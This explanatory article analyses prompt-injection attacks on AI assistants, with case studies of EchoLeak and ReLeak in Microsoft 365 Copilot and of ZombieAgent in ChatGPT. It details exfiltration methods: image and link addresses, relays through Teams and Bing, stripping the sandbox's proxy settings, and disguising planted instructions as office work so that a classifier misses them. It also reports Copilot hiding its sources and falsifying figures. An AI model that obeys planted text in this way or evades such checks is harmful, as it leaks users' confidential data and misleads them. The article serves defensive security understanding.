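# How Design Choices and User Habits Expose AI Products to Attack

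## How an AI product reads, remembers and acts, and where attackers get in

An AI assistant is a large language model with ordinary software around it. The model is a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text, a small piece at a time. It cannot open a mailbox or send a message on its own. The surrounding software collects the model's input, shows the user the output and, in newer products, carries out actions the model proposes, such as sending an email or changing a file. A product that works through many such actions in a row is usually called an AI agent.

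The product's security depends heavily on that surrounding software. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in a sealed-off chatbot and dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database. A system's attack surface is every point at which an outsider can influence it or get data out of it. For an assistant, that includes any email, web page or shared document that might reach the model.

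### One request, from question to action

In a hypothetical case, a tenant asks an AI assistant with access to her email and cloud storage what her landlord decided about the lease and whether she owes anything.

Outsiders have the least control over the user's question, but they do have some. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes a web page that secretly adds instructions to any text a visitor copies from it. When the visitor pastes that text into an assistant, they submit the attacker's instructions as part of their own question.

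The model's training covers nothing about this lease, so the product next retrieves relevant passages, perhaps from the web and certainly from the tenant's mail and files. It reaches the mail and files through connectors, which let an assistant read or act in another service with the user's access. Strangers can easily get in at this step. Anyone who knows the tenant's email address can add a message to the material being searched, and anyone can publish a web page and push it up the search results. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a page, even ones invisible to a human visitor, could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser when it read that page. They also showed that an image could carry instructions, and that a short planted text could direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

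Many assistants also have persistent memory, which stores notes between conversations and adds them to later ones. An instruction that gets into those notes can remain there after the email that carried it is gone.

The product then assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model receives to produce its next output. It typically joins the maker's standing instructions, a list of available tools, the memory notes, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages and the new question. A stranger's email is now in the same input as the maker's rules. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about this problem since 2022, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Tokens are the fragments of words in which a model processes text.

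The model produces an answer from this context, and any passage in the context can shape that answer. A landlord who wanted to hide a rent rise could insert a line asking for a summary that omits it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) has a similar example, in which hidden text in a flat's listing pushes an assistant to recommend the flat regardless of the user's criteria.

Displaying the answer has caused a good deal of trouble. Models write in a simple markup that the app turns into headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the app requests it from the server named in the picture's address, and that address can also carry other data. So if planted text gets the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains the tenant's bank balance, the app sends the balance there when it displays the answer. Any route by which data can leave the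 product and reach an attacker is an exfiltration channel. In a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the channel was an automatically loaded image. Such an attack is called zero-click because it needs nothing from the victim beyond normal use. If the victim had to click a link in the answer, the attack would be one-click.

Some of the model's outputs are structured requests, for instance to search a calendar or send an email, which ordinary code in the product carries out. The result goes back into the context, the model produces its next output, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Each round can bring in new text from outside. To control these actions, makers mainly use permission prompts, which ask the user to approve an action before it runs, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit which files, networks or programs the code inside them can reach.

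*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches the weak points along this route to older classes of web vulnerability. For instance, careless handling of a model's output corresponds to flaws that let data run as code, and an agent with too much freedom corresponds to unauthorised action. Security engineers have decades of practice with both kinds of flaw, but much less with the model itself, which takes in text from every source together.

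### Why labels do not keep instructions and data apart

In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in content that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Greshake and colleagues introduced the concept in 2023. It differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get the model to break its rules, because here the user is the victim, or at least the person whose access the attacker uses.

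*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a hypothetical recruiting tool that scores CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview, and the model follows it. David C explains that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions because it only predicts the next token. A database can keep commands separate from data, so he thinks the comparison with older injection attacks misleads people.

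Model makers have tried to teach models the distinction by labeling each part of the context with a role (maker, user, tool result) and training the model to give some roles priority over others, a scheme known as the instruction hierarchy. Two studies from 2026 show that these labels only weakly constrain what models do.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of conflicting instructions, such as two different naming styles for the same data field. They kept the wording fixed and changed only where each line appeared and which role carried it. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the first won 72 to 95% of the time. Splitting them across two messages cut the first line's win rate by 20 to 61 percentage points. A policy placed first, in the slot reserved for the operator, lost most of its conflicts with later lines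 in all of Alibaba's Qwen models, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly upheld it in tasks where they had to act. At most 2.9% of the replies that picked a side flagged or hedged the conflict, so users would rarely learn of it. The study tested mostly harmless conflicts in open models, with no attacker involved, and the largest commercial systems may do better. It still shows that a role label is one influence among several, and that position can outweigh it.

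In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal states to estimate which role the model assigns to each piece of text. They trained the probes on identical web text under different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then took a conversation containing text in the characteristic style of one role. The probe's estimate of the probability that this text belonged to that role was 85% under the correct label, 83% with no labels and 85% under a wrong label. Style outweighed the label, and outsiders control the style of the text they write. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. When the researchers reworded planted text to keep its argument but remove the imitated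 style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Models may still hold some trace of the difference between instructions and data. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports that in two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a probe could tell from internal states whether a sentence served as an instruction or as data. It scored about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the experiment swapped quotation marks and formatting between the two. But the role of each sentence in those prompts was set by surrounding phrases such as "summarize this note", which an attacker can also write. The signal might still become a useful defence, but at present nothing guarantees that it governs what the model does.

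### The confused deputy and least privilege

Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

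Hardy observed that the output routine was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received its licence, so no single line of code was at fault. The compiler "serves two masters", he wrote, because it draws some authority from the user who runs it and some from its own licence, and it cannot keep the two apart. This makes it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate access for someone who lacks that access. Blocking the billing file by name would have protected only that file. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user would give the compiler a token for his own output file, and could not point it at the billing file because he would have no token for that one.

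An assistant with a connected mailbox fits the description closely, because it acts with the tenant's access while strangers write part of the text that steers it. David C thinks the assistant is harder to secure than the compiler, since engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable" and they can only limit the damage. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger is not allowed to send mail from the tenant's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's message should not be able to either.

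This rule rests on a much older one, the principle of least privilege. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They saw the principle's main purpose as limiting the damage from an accident or error, so it suits a component that will sometimes fail. It is harder to apply to a general assistant than to a payroll program, which has one job whose requirements its designer can list. A general assistant's selling point is that it can handle requests nobody predicted, so its makers are drawn towards granting broad access once and keeping it.

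### The lethal trifecta

An agent is vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data off. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta." An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content for the agent to collect the private data and send it out.

This kind of theft works only if the agent can access private data, reads text from outsiders and has a way to send data out. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing, and if no outsider's text reaches the model, nobody can plant the instruction. If the agent has no route out, planted text may still steer it, but the data stays inside. Removing the route out usually takes away the least usefulness, since a mail assistant that cannot read mail is pointless, while one that cannot load pictures from unknown servers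 is only a bit plainer. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which people had demonstrated such thefts, and noted that almost all the vendors had responded by closing the route out.

The three parts can be hard to spot in practice. Ordinary email counts as untrusted content. GitHub, the code-hosting service, offered a connector that combined all three parts because it could read issues that anyone may file, read private code and publish changes. Ways to send data out are the hardest to count, since Willison includes any web request, any image and any link a user might click. Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, had restricted the addresses from which its AI agent's answers could load images. In September 2025 Willison reported that researchers at the firm Noma Security had found an expired domain still on the approved list, registered it and received customers' contact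 data in a demonstration. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control on outbound links.

An injection can still do harm when the routes for sending data out are closed. The tenant's summary can still leave out the rent rise. Greshake and colleagues catalogued fraud, in which a search assistant presents a scam site as trustworthy, and attacks that make the assistant useless. An agent that can delete files can delete the wrong ones without sending data anywhere. A manipulated answer can also leak data through the user, by persuading her to type her password into a page the attacker runs. In its description of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which restricts outbound requests, OpenAI acknowledges that an injection "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response", as quoted by Willison.

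### What design settles and what use settles

| | Decided by the maker | Decided by the user |
|---|---|---|
| What the product reads | Whether hidden text reaches the model; whether new mail goes in automatically | How much outside content passes through the assistant |
| What it can reach | Which data and functions a connector exposes; whether reading comes bundled with sending | Which accounts stay connected; whether a task runs logged in |
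| What runs unasked | Which actions and network requests need approval | Whether the checks stay on, and whether anyone reads them |

The design choices in the left column matter more. A tenant cannot spot an instruction she cannot see, and she cannot change how the app loads images, however careful she is. Microsoft's *Think Like an Ethical Design Hacker*, a guide for its product designers, singles out "invisible automations" such as automatic fetching and summarising. It advises that an assistant should take in only the text its user can see and should fetch outside links only with approval. Defaults are also design choices. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should start by allowing no access, because a mistake in such a system blocks something legitimate and people notice, whereas a mistake in an open system can go unseen for years. A secure default applies this idea to consumer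 products by making the factory setting safe for someone who never opens the settings page.

Users still control a fair amount of the risk. OpenAI advises them to run browsing tasks logged out where possible, read confirmations carefully, and give narrow instructions, since a request to review all mail and do whatever it calls for makes it easier for planted text to redirect the product. Willison warns that once users start combining tools from different sources, vendors cannot protect them. Both points are sound, but they are hard to act on for people who have never heard of prompt injection. Reading every confirmation is especially hard because of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve prompts unread once they become frequent.

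### A simple model of exposure

Rough arithmetic shows how the two columns interact. Let n be the number of outside items (emails, pages, documents) that the assistant reads in a month, a the share of them that carry an attack, s the chance that the model complies with an attack it reads, and c the chance that some check stops the resulting action. A single item then does harm with probability a·s·(1 − c). It does no harm with probability 1 − a·s·(1 − c), and all n items pass without harm with that probability raised to the power n. The chance of at least one successful attack in the month is therefore

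P = 1 − (1 − a·s·(1 − c))^n

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves. In this example, one item in 2,000 carries an attack and there are no checks (c = 0).

| Invented case | n | s | P per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads what the user asks it to read | 600 | 5% | about 1.5% |
| Assistant reads the whole inbox automatically | 3,000 | 5% | about 7.2% |
| Automatic reading, model half as likely to comply | 3,000 | 2.5% | about 3.7% |

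When P is small, it is roughly n·a·s·(1 − c), so it changes in proportion to each factor. Automatic reading multiplies n by five, and making the model twice as resistant removes only about three-fifths of the added risk. To bring P back to 1.5%, s would have to fall to 1%. A check that stops half of all attacks reduces P exactly as much as halving s, as long as it keeps stopping half. The extra 2,400 items are read because of a setting, which may have been on by default, and not because the user decided to read them.

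P measures how often an attack succeeds but not how much damage it does. The damage depends on what the assistant can access, which least privilege restricts.

This formula's results can't be trusted with real numbers, partly because it treats items as independent, while attacks tend to come in campaigns. Suppose the month's average of 0.3 attacks (600 items at one in 2,000) arrives as ten emails at once in 3% of months. With s at 5%, the chance of harm falls slightly, from 1.5% to about 1.2%. If all ten emails carry identical text that either works or fails as a batch, it falls much further. Clustering alone therefore makes the formula overstate the risk for a typical user in a typical month.

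The other reason, which matters more and has the opposite effect, is that attackers adapt, so s is not constant. An s of 5% might mean that the model complies at random one time in twenty, or that one wording in twenty works almost every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds the wording has an s close to 100%, and the first row of the table goes from 1.5% to about 26%. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which human testers, free to keep trying, approached 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on standard injection tests. The share a also changes. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique to a significant degree, but expected them to put serious effort into it.

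Willison argues that 99% "is a failing grade" in application security because an adversary will look for the other 1%. Better models have since weakened that argument somewhat. In July 2026 Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three of its newest models. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and attempts drawn from 72 scenarios are not fully independent. The test also could not include attacks that nobody had thought of yet. Willison said in August 2026 that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any such safeguard could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine setup step,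 and he resolved to put more effort into running agents with no access to data or tools that could do harm.

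## How an unread email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Employees ask it questions about their work, such as what a client agreed to last month or which version of a budget is current. It searches the employee's mailbox, Teams chats and files, along with the company's SharePoint sites (shared document libraries), and adds the passages that best match the question to the model's context. *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

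Although only a company's own staff can log in to Copilot, anyone can send email to the mailboxes it searches. A stranger's email goes into the same searchable store as salary lists and draft contracts, and if the search retrieves it, the model receives it together with those files.

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the firm Aim Security, found that a single email could get confidential data out of a company this way, and told Microsoft. The group named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) described the flaw on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it. Willison saw it as an extended variant of the thefts he had been collecting from other products. It stood out because the attacker needed only an email address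 and the message got past so many defences.

### How the email reaches the model

According to Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the attack email does nothing until the victim asks Copilot a question close enough to the email's topic for the search to return it. Although the attack is zero-click, the victim does have to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral likewise assume that the victim is an employee who uses the assistant at least occasionally.

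Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search works internally, so Ravia assumes the usual design. In that design, a program converts each passage of text into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the user's question the same way, and the search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. An email about one subject therefore turns up only for questions on that subject or similar ones, so an attacker has to guess what the victim will ask.

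Aim Labs got round this by making one email match many questions, a technique it called RAG spraying. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the industry's name for answering from retrieved passages. These systems cut a long email into chunks, and each chunk can match a question on its own. The researchers first considered repeating the instructions with random misspellings. A language model can still follow misspelled text, but the program that converts text into numbers for the search may give each garbled copy a different position. In a test with one of OpenAI's indexing models, a text and its garbled copy scored as low as 0.7 for similarity, on a measure where identical texts score 1. That was lower than the score for two unrelated topics, greeting cards and the philosophy of science.

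They did not know which indexing model Copilot used, so they could not use this trick well. Instead, they wrote a simpler email laid out like a staff handbook, with sections on everyday topics such as onboarding and leave and the same instructions under every heading. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is hard to say how reliably this worked on a real employee.

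The email's layout and the victim's habits both affect the chance that Copilot retrieves the email. Suppose, as an invented example, that each question an employee asks has a 2% chance of falling near any one subject. If the email covers k subjects and the employee asks q questions in a week, the chance that at least one question retrieves the email is 1 − (1 − 0.02k)^q.

| Invented case | 2 questions a week | 20 questions a week |
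|---|---|---|
| Email on one subject | about 4% | about 33% |
| Email on ten subjects | about 36% | about 99% |

The real chances are probably lower, because a search returns only a few passages, and some may come from the company's genuine onboarding guide instead of the email. Still, an employee who relies on Copilot all day gives the email many more opportunities to be retrieved than a colleague who uses it occasionally, even though the heavier use isn't careless.

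The user's question also affects what leaks. The planted instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive material in its context. According to Ravia, that could be material from earlier in the chat, documents Copilot had fetched for the question, or details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. If someone had spent the morning asking Copilot about an acquisition and then asked how parental leave works, the acquisition papers could have leaked.

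### Four safeguards and the assumption behind each

Microsoft had expected attacks of this general kind, and the email had to get past four defences.

The first was a classifier, a program trained to sort incoming text into harmless and suspicious before the model processes it. Microsoft calls it the XPIA classifier, after cross-prompt injection attack, its name for indirect prompt injection. It could work only if malicious instructions looked different from ordinary mail, for example because they addressed an AI system. Aim Labs wrote its email as though the instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant. Office mail is full of such instructions, so the classifier had little to detect. Ravia blames the shortage of good examples of real attacks to train on. More examples would probably help, but a request to gather the project figures can be innocent from a colleague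 and an attack when a stranger sends it in the same words. Ravia calls detecting such an email inherently difficult, "though not completely unattainable".

The second defence removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the user could click on them. Copilot cannot send email by itself, but the researchers could get data out through a link with the data written into its address. The designers had assumed that their filter would recognise every way of writing a link. In the markup that models use, an author can put the address right beside the link text, or put it elsewhere in the answer and connect the two with a label. The filter removed only links in the first form, although the app displayed both as working links. Filters often fail like this when one program checks a text and another interprets it, because attackers can exploit any difference in how the two read it.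 A check inside the code that draws the link would be harder to bypass, because that code has to find the address anyway.

At this point the researchers had a one-click attack. Images use almost the same markup as links, and the filter had the same gap for them. The app loads images automatically, so an image with the data in its address would have sent that data out as soon as the answer appeared. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would at most have noticed what looked like a broken image.

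At first, a third defence, the Content Security Policy, stopped this. A website sends this policy to the browser with its pages to list the domains from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. The browser blocks anything from other domains. Copilot's list for images had more than two dozen entries, nearly all for Microsoft's own services, and the attacker's server was not among them.

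The list of trusted domains left a gap because some services on those domains fetch outside addresses on request. The researchers first found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that required no action from the victim. The browser requested a picture from Teams, which the policy allowed. Teams then sent a request to the outside address it had been given, which contained the stolen data, and the attacker's server recorded the request.

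A Content Security Policy restricts which servers the browser can contact, and in this attack the browser contacted only permitted ones. The policy does not control whether those servers pass requests on to outsiders. The Salesforce list described earlier failed because a domain on it had expired, but Microsoft still owned every domain in the EchoLeak route. Clubic's *Comment Microsoft 365 Copilot a pu transformer Bing en relais d'exfiltration*, a French article on a later Copilot flaw, recommends that security teams review any permitted domain whose services can fetch an address supplied by a user. That would be a lot of work for a company of Microsoft's size, and several entries on Copilot's list covered every service under a domain, including any that other teams might add later. It would be simpler to stop the app from loading images from addresses the model has written.

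The last defence was the list of sources. Copilot normally cites the emails and documents behind an answer, so the user might notice that a strange message played a part. But the model chose what to cite, and the planted text was already steering the model. Aim Labs had written in the email, as if to a human recipient, that it must never be referred to for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. A list compiled by the search code from the items it retrieved would not have had that weakness, though it might have been long and most users might have skipped it.

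### LLM scope violation

Aim Labs argued that "prompt injection" was too broad a label for this and proposed a narrower one, "LLM scope violation". This occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make a large language model (LLM) use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the organisation caused the model to search documents from inside it. Ravia regards the sentence directing the model to data beyond the email as the attack's main warning sign.

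Ravia defends the narrower term with an example from older software security. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Engineers gave a separate name to overflows in one region of memory, the stack, and then developed a specific protection that stops most attacks exploiting them. Ravia hopes a precise name will lead to a similar protection here. Aim Security sold a guardrail against scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to want the category recognised, but the definition is still useful because it shifts attention from how an email is worded to what it gets access to.

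The idea is close to Hardy's confused deputy. Ravia makes a similar comparison to a low-privilege Unix program that reaches protected files through a second program with higher privileges. In EchoLeak, Copilot's permission check worked properly. Copilot could read the documents because it was acting for an employee who was allowed to read them. The check did not cover whose instructions Copilot was following.

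Scope violations are harder to prevent than to define. Reddy and Gujral suggest tagging all outside content and telling the model to treat tagged text as having no authority. They think this kind of strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak. That seems optimistic, at least for the tags, because role labels only weakly constrained models in tests by Laddha and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues. A stricter approach is to keep outside mail out of the context whenever internal documents are in it. This would make Copilot much less useful, since many real questions involve both what a client wrote and what the company had promised. Researchers have proposed system designs that separate instructions from data with less loss of usefulness.

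### What Microsoft changed after EchoLeak

Microsoft began to repair EchoLeak in April 2025 and finished in May, about four months after the report. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent* lists the flaw's severity as critical. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded pictures and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. They also mention reports of new options that keep Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts.

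These changes closed the route that Aim Labs had demonstrated, but outside text could still steer the model, and over the following year researchers kept finding ways to exploit this. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory of 7 May 2026, covers one such leak, CVE-2026-26129. A second Microsoft advisory with the same title covers another, CVE-2026-26164, which again required no action from customers. The security firm Varonis found two more flaws, CoSnitch and SearchLeak, which both required the victim to click a link. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch.

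The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes a finding by Håkon Måløy, who reported it to Microsoft and published it 144 days later, on 28 July 2026. He hid instructions in a Word document. When Copilot used that document as a source for a new report, it halved every financial figure and copied the hidden instructions into the finished file. Måløy then started a second draft with only the infected report attached, and Copilot again halved the figures and copied the instructions. The infected report was by then an ordinary internal file with no trace of its outside origin, so a rule that distrusts outside documents would have let it through. The instructions spread only when someone ran another drafting session.

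Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. It blocked the wording Måløy had used and moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy says that the full attack worked with altered wording on the still newer GPT-5.6 a day later, and that attacks of this type still worked when he published. He is the only source for those retests, and he withheld the full text of his instructions, so outsiders cannot easily repeat them. If he is right, blocking one wording and changing the model did little to stop such attacks. The Hacker News also notes Microsoft's own statement that its injection classifiers may not be available in every Copilot scenario.

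### ReLeak: three more ways out

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's research group became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the group published a second set of findings about Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three zero-click attack chains, each starting with an email from outside and ending with company data on an outside server. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them against Copilot. Attackers could presumably automate the search in the same way.

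The email got past the XPIA classifier in much the same way as in 2025. Copilot refused a direct instruction but complied when the researchers presented the same request as a routine business requirement for completing the user's task. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot sent data out without asking the victim. The researchers had three ways to get the data out, all different from 2025.

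| Way out | Identifier | Limit it avoided | Fixed (2026) | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture address that Bing fetches | CVE-2026-124115 | Content Security Policy in the browser | 15 November | Not yet public |
| Link in a generated document | CVE-2026-124132 | Controls on what the chat window loads | 11 November | Not yet public |
| Code that Copilot runs | CVE-2026-78501 | Network block around the code | 17 September | 8.6 of 10 (high) |

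The dates and the score come from Infosecurity Magazine, which found that the first two identifiers were still "reserved" in early December, meaning the catalogue had assigned the numbers but published no details.

The picture route works like EchoLeak but uses a different relay. Copilot wrote the confidential data into the address of a picture, the browser requested the picture through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker's server. TechRadar names Teams as the relay, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* both name Bing. Bing was already on the list of permitted image domains that Ravia published in 2025. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that Bing was also the relay in SearchLeak. Microsoft fixed that flaw in early June 2026, and it received Cato's reports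 between 29 July and 20 August. Bing could still pass data out some weeks after the fix, perhaps because the fix covered only the Bing function that SearchLeak had used, or only an earlier step in that attack.

The second route avoided the browser. Copilot can produce Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and the researchers got it to put a link with the data in its address in one. Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, where a Microsoft background service inspected it and visited the link. Rules about which pictures the chat window may load do not apply to a program on Microsoft's servers. Punto Informatico reports that the link could be fetched even after the chat had ended, so closing the window would not have stopped the leak. The service was probably written for files that people create, and visiting the links in those files is fairly harmless as long as no outsider can get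 data into them.

The third route used Copilot's code interpreter, a sandbox in which Copilot runs short programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Microsoft said in its documentation that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. According to TechRadar, settings inside the sandbox routed programs' traffic through an intermediary, and the researchers had Copilot remove those settings, after which its code could connect directly to the internet. A sandbox's network limit has to be set outside the sandbox, where the code it restricts cannot change it. Of the three flaws, this one should be the easiest to repair properly, because it is an ordinary configuration mistake and any engineer can test whether the repair works.

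The three routes worked independently, and Cato did not show them working together. The company said it knew of no affected customers.

Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, while Infosecurity Magazine called Microsoft's reaction prompt. Both judgments are defensible. Microsoft fixed the first flaw within about seven weeks of the first report and the last within about fifteen, which compares well with EchoLeak's four months. But Microsoft had repaired particular routes, and the group that found EchoLeak later found three more. Cato sells protection for AI systems, and its test does not measure how much harder the attacks had become. Still, the details support its main point. In both years, an email from a stranger could direct the model as long as it read like office work, and by 2026 the product had more places from which data could leave. Whenever Copilot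 gains a new kind of output, another Microsoft service has to open, scan or display it, and the people who built that service may never have considered that an outsider could influence what it receives.

### Old sharing settings and the size of the leak

A tricked Copilot can leak at most what its user has permission to view, a limit that Microsoft stresses. The damage therefore depends largely on how broad those permissions are, and in many companies they are far too broad. People Matters, citing a report in Fortune, lists the usual causes as outdated sharing settings, public links and groups with too many members. For example, a folder opened to all employees for a project years ago may still be open to them.

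Before AI assistants, this did limited harm because nobody went looking. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told Fortune that permission systems were "built on an assumption that adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans", and that agents do not get frustrated or tired. Each time an employee asks a question, Copilot searches everything that employee may open. In a TikTok sketch by Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of The Confluencial, an employee asks Copilot to help draft her performance goals and learns from a restructuring plan it found that her job may end in February. Bargury says his firm has seen many real cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it.

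In such cases the employee sees too much, and no attacker is involved. Over-broad sharing also changes what an outsider can get from an attack like EchoLeak. If only three people can open the acquisition file, an attacker has to reach one of them, and that person has to ask a question that retrieves the email. If everyone can open the file, any employee who asks such a question can expose it. In the weakest case in the invented table above, an employee who asks two questions a week has about a 4% chance of retrieving a one-subject email. If the attacker sends that email to fifty such employees, the chance that at least one of them retrieves it is about 87%, assuming that they ask their questions independently. ReLeak may have been worse in this respect than EchoLeak. Ravia says EchoLeak could steal whatever was in the model's context, while Infosecurity Magazine says ReLeak's planted instructions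 could make Copilot retrieve information the employee had access to.

A company can reduce this risk by applying least privilege to staff accounts, which limits the loss however the data gets out. Bargury, whose firm sells agent security, is sceptical of this kind of work. He compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to "a game of Whac-a-Mole" and recommends watching what agents do and reacting fast. His objection applies better to agents that run on a user's own computer, where they may find files nobody meant to give them, than to Copilot, which Microsoft says stays within the user's permissions. Monitoring also has trouble with an attack like EchoLeak, which is over as soon as an answer appears on the screen and looks like a picture that failed to load.

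Microsoft's limit on what Copilot can read has also failed at least once. People Matters reports that Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite policies meant to protect them. Microsoft has since fixed this. The users already had access to these emails, but administrators who relied on the labels to keep messages from Copilot would have been wrong about what it could read.

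### What users could have done

Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, "no admin configuration or user behavior could have prevented the exploitation" of EchoLeak. Ordinary caution would not have helped, because victims did not have to open the email or click on a link, and they saw no warning. The attack ran when they asked Copilot about something else. Employees who never used Copilot would have been safe, but avoiding the product is not a practical safeguard. Tighter sharing permissions would have reduced the amount of data stolen but would not have prevented the theft.

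Microsoft's statements fit this claim. It repaired the flaw on its own servers and told customers they needed to do nothing, which is reassuring for administrators but also means they never controlled the defence. Ravia reports that Microsoft also confirmed no customers were affected, while Reddy and Gujral say more cautiously that there was no evidence of real-world use. The cautious wording is probably better, because an attacker using EchoLeak would have hidden the email from the list of sources, and in the demonstrated route the request to the attacker's server went through Microsoft's own service. Microsoft was well placed to look for signs of this in its records, but outsiders have little means of checking what it found.

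The Word attack that Måløy found depends partly on the user's choices, since someone has to start a drafting session. He advises people to treat outside documents as untrusted, review attachments before they start, and check what Copilot has written before sharing it. He also says that nothing a customer can do fully solves the problem, and two details of his test support this. In the first session, Copilot found the malicious file while searching OneDrive for a quarterly report, without Måløy attaching it. The file was outside the folder that held the other sources, but Copilot selected it as relevant and included it. The instructions were also in white text on a white page, so a person reading the page could not see them. Word removes colour and font size before it sends a document's text to the model, so the model received the hidden instructions as ordinary text, contrary to the advice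 in Microsoft's own design guide.

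## ChatGPT's connected accounts, memory and Lockdown Mode

Employers set up Microsoft 365 Copilot to read employees' mail and files from the start. ChatGPT starts without that access, and users usually add it one account at a time. OpenAI called these links connectors until the feature left beta in December 2025 and now calls them apps, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Users can link Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, Teams, GitHub and other services in a few clicks.

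*ZombieAgent*, the security firm Radware's report on flaws it found in ChatGPT, points out that every linked account gives an attacker data to steal and a place to plant instructions. If a user has linked Gmail, Drive and GitHub, a stranger's email could in principle lead ChatGPT to a contract in Drive or private code in GitHub.

Persistent memory can make an attack last longer. Memory is on by default in ChatGPT, as Tenable's *HackedGPT* explains, and ChatGPT can save details it rates as important without being asked. An instruction planted in one chat normally has no effect on the next, but one saved to memory can affect every chat until someone deletes it. If a hypothetical user starts ten chats a day and checks saved memories once a month, the instruction could affect about 300 chats instead of one.

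### ZombieAgent

Radware had already found one way to steal email through ChatGPT. In 2025 its researchers sent themselves an email with hidden instructions, then used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that researches questions across many sources. It searched the inbox for names and addresses and sent them to a web address the researchers controlled. MyBroadband's *ChatGPT security flaw could have let hackers steal Gmail data* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw, known as ShadowLeak, on 3 September 2025, and that Radware had no evidence of real attacks.

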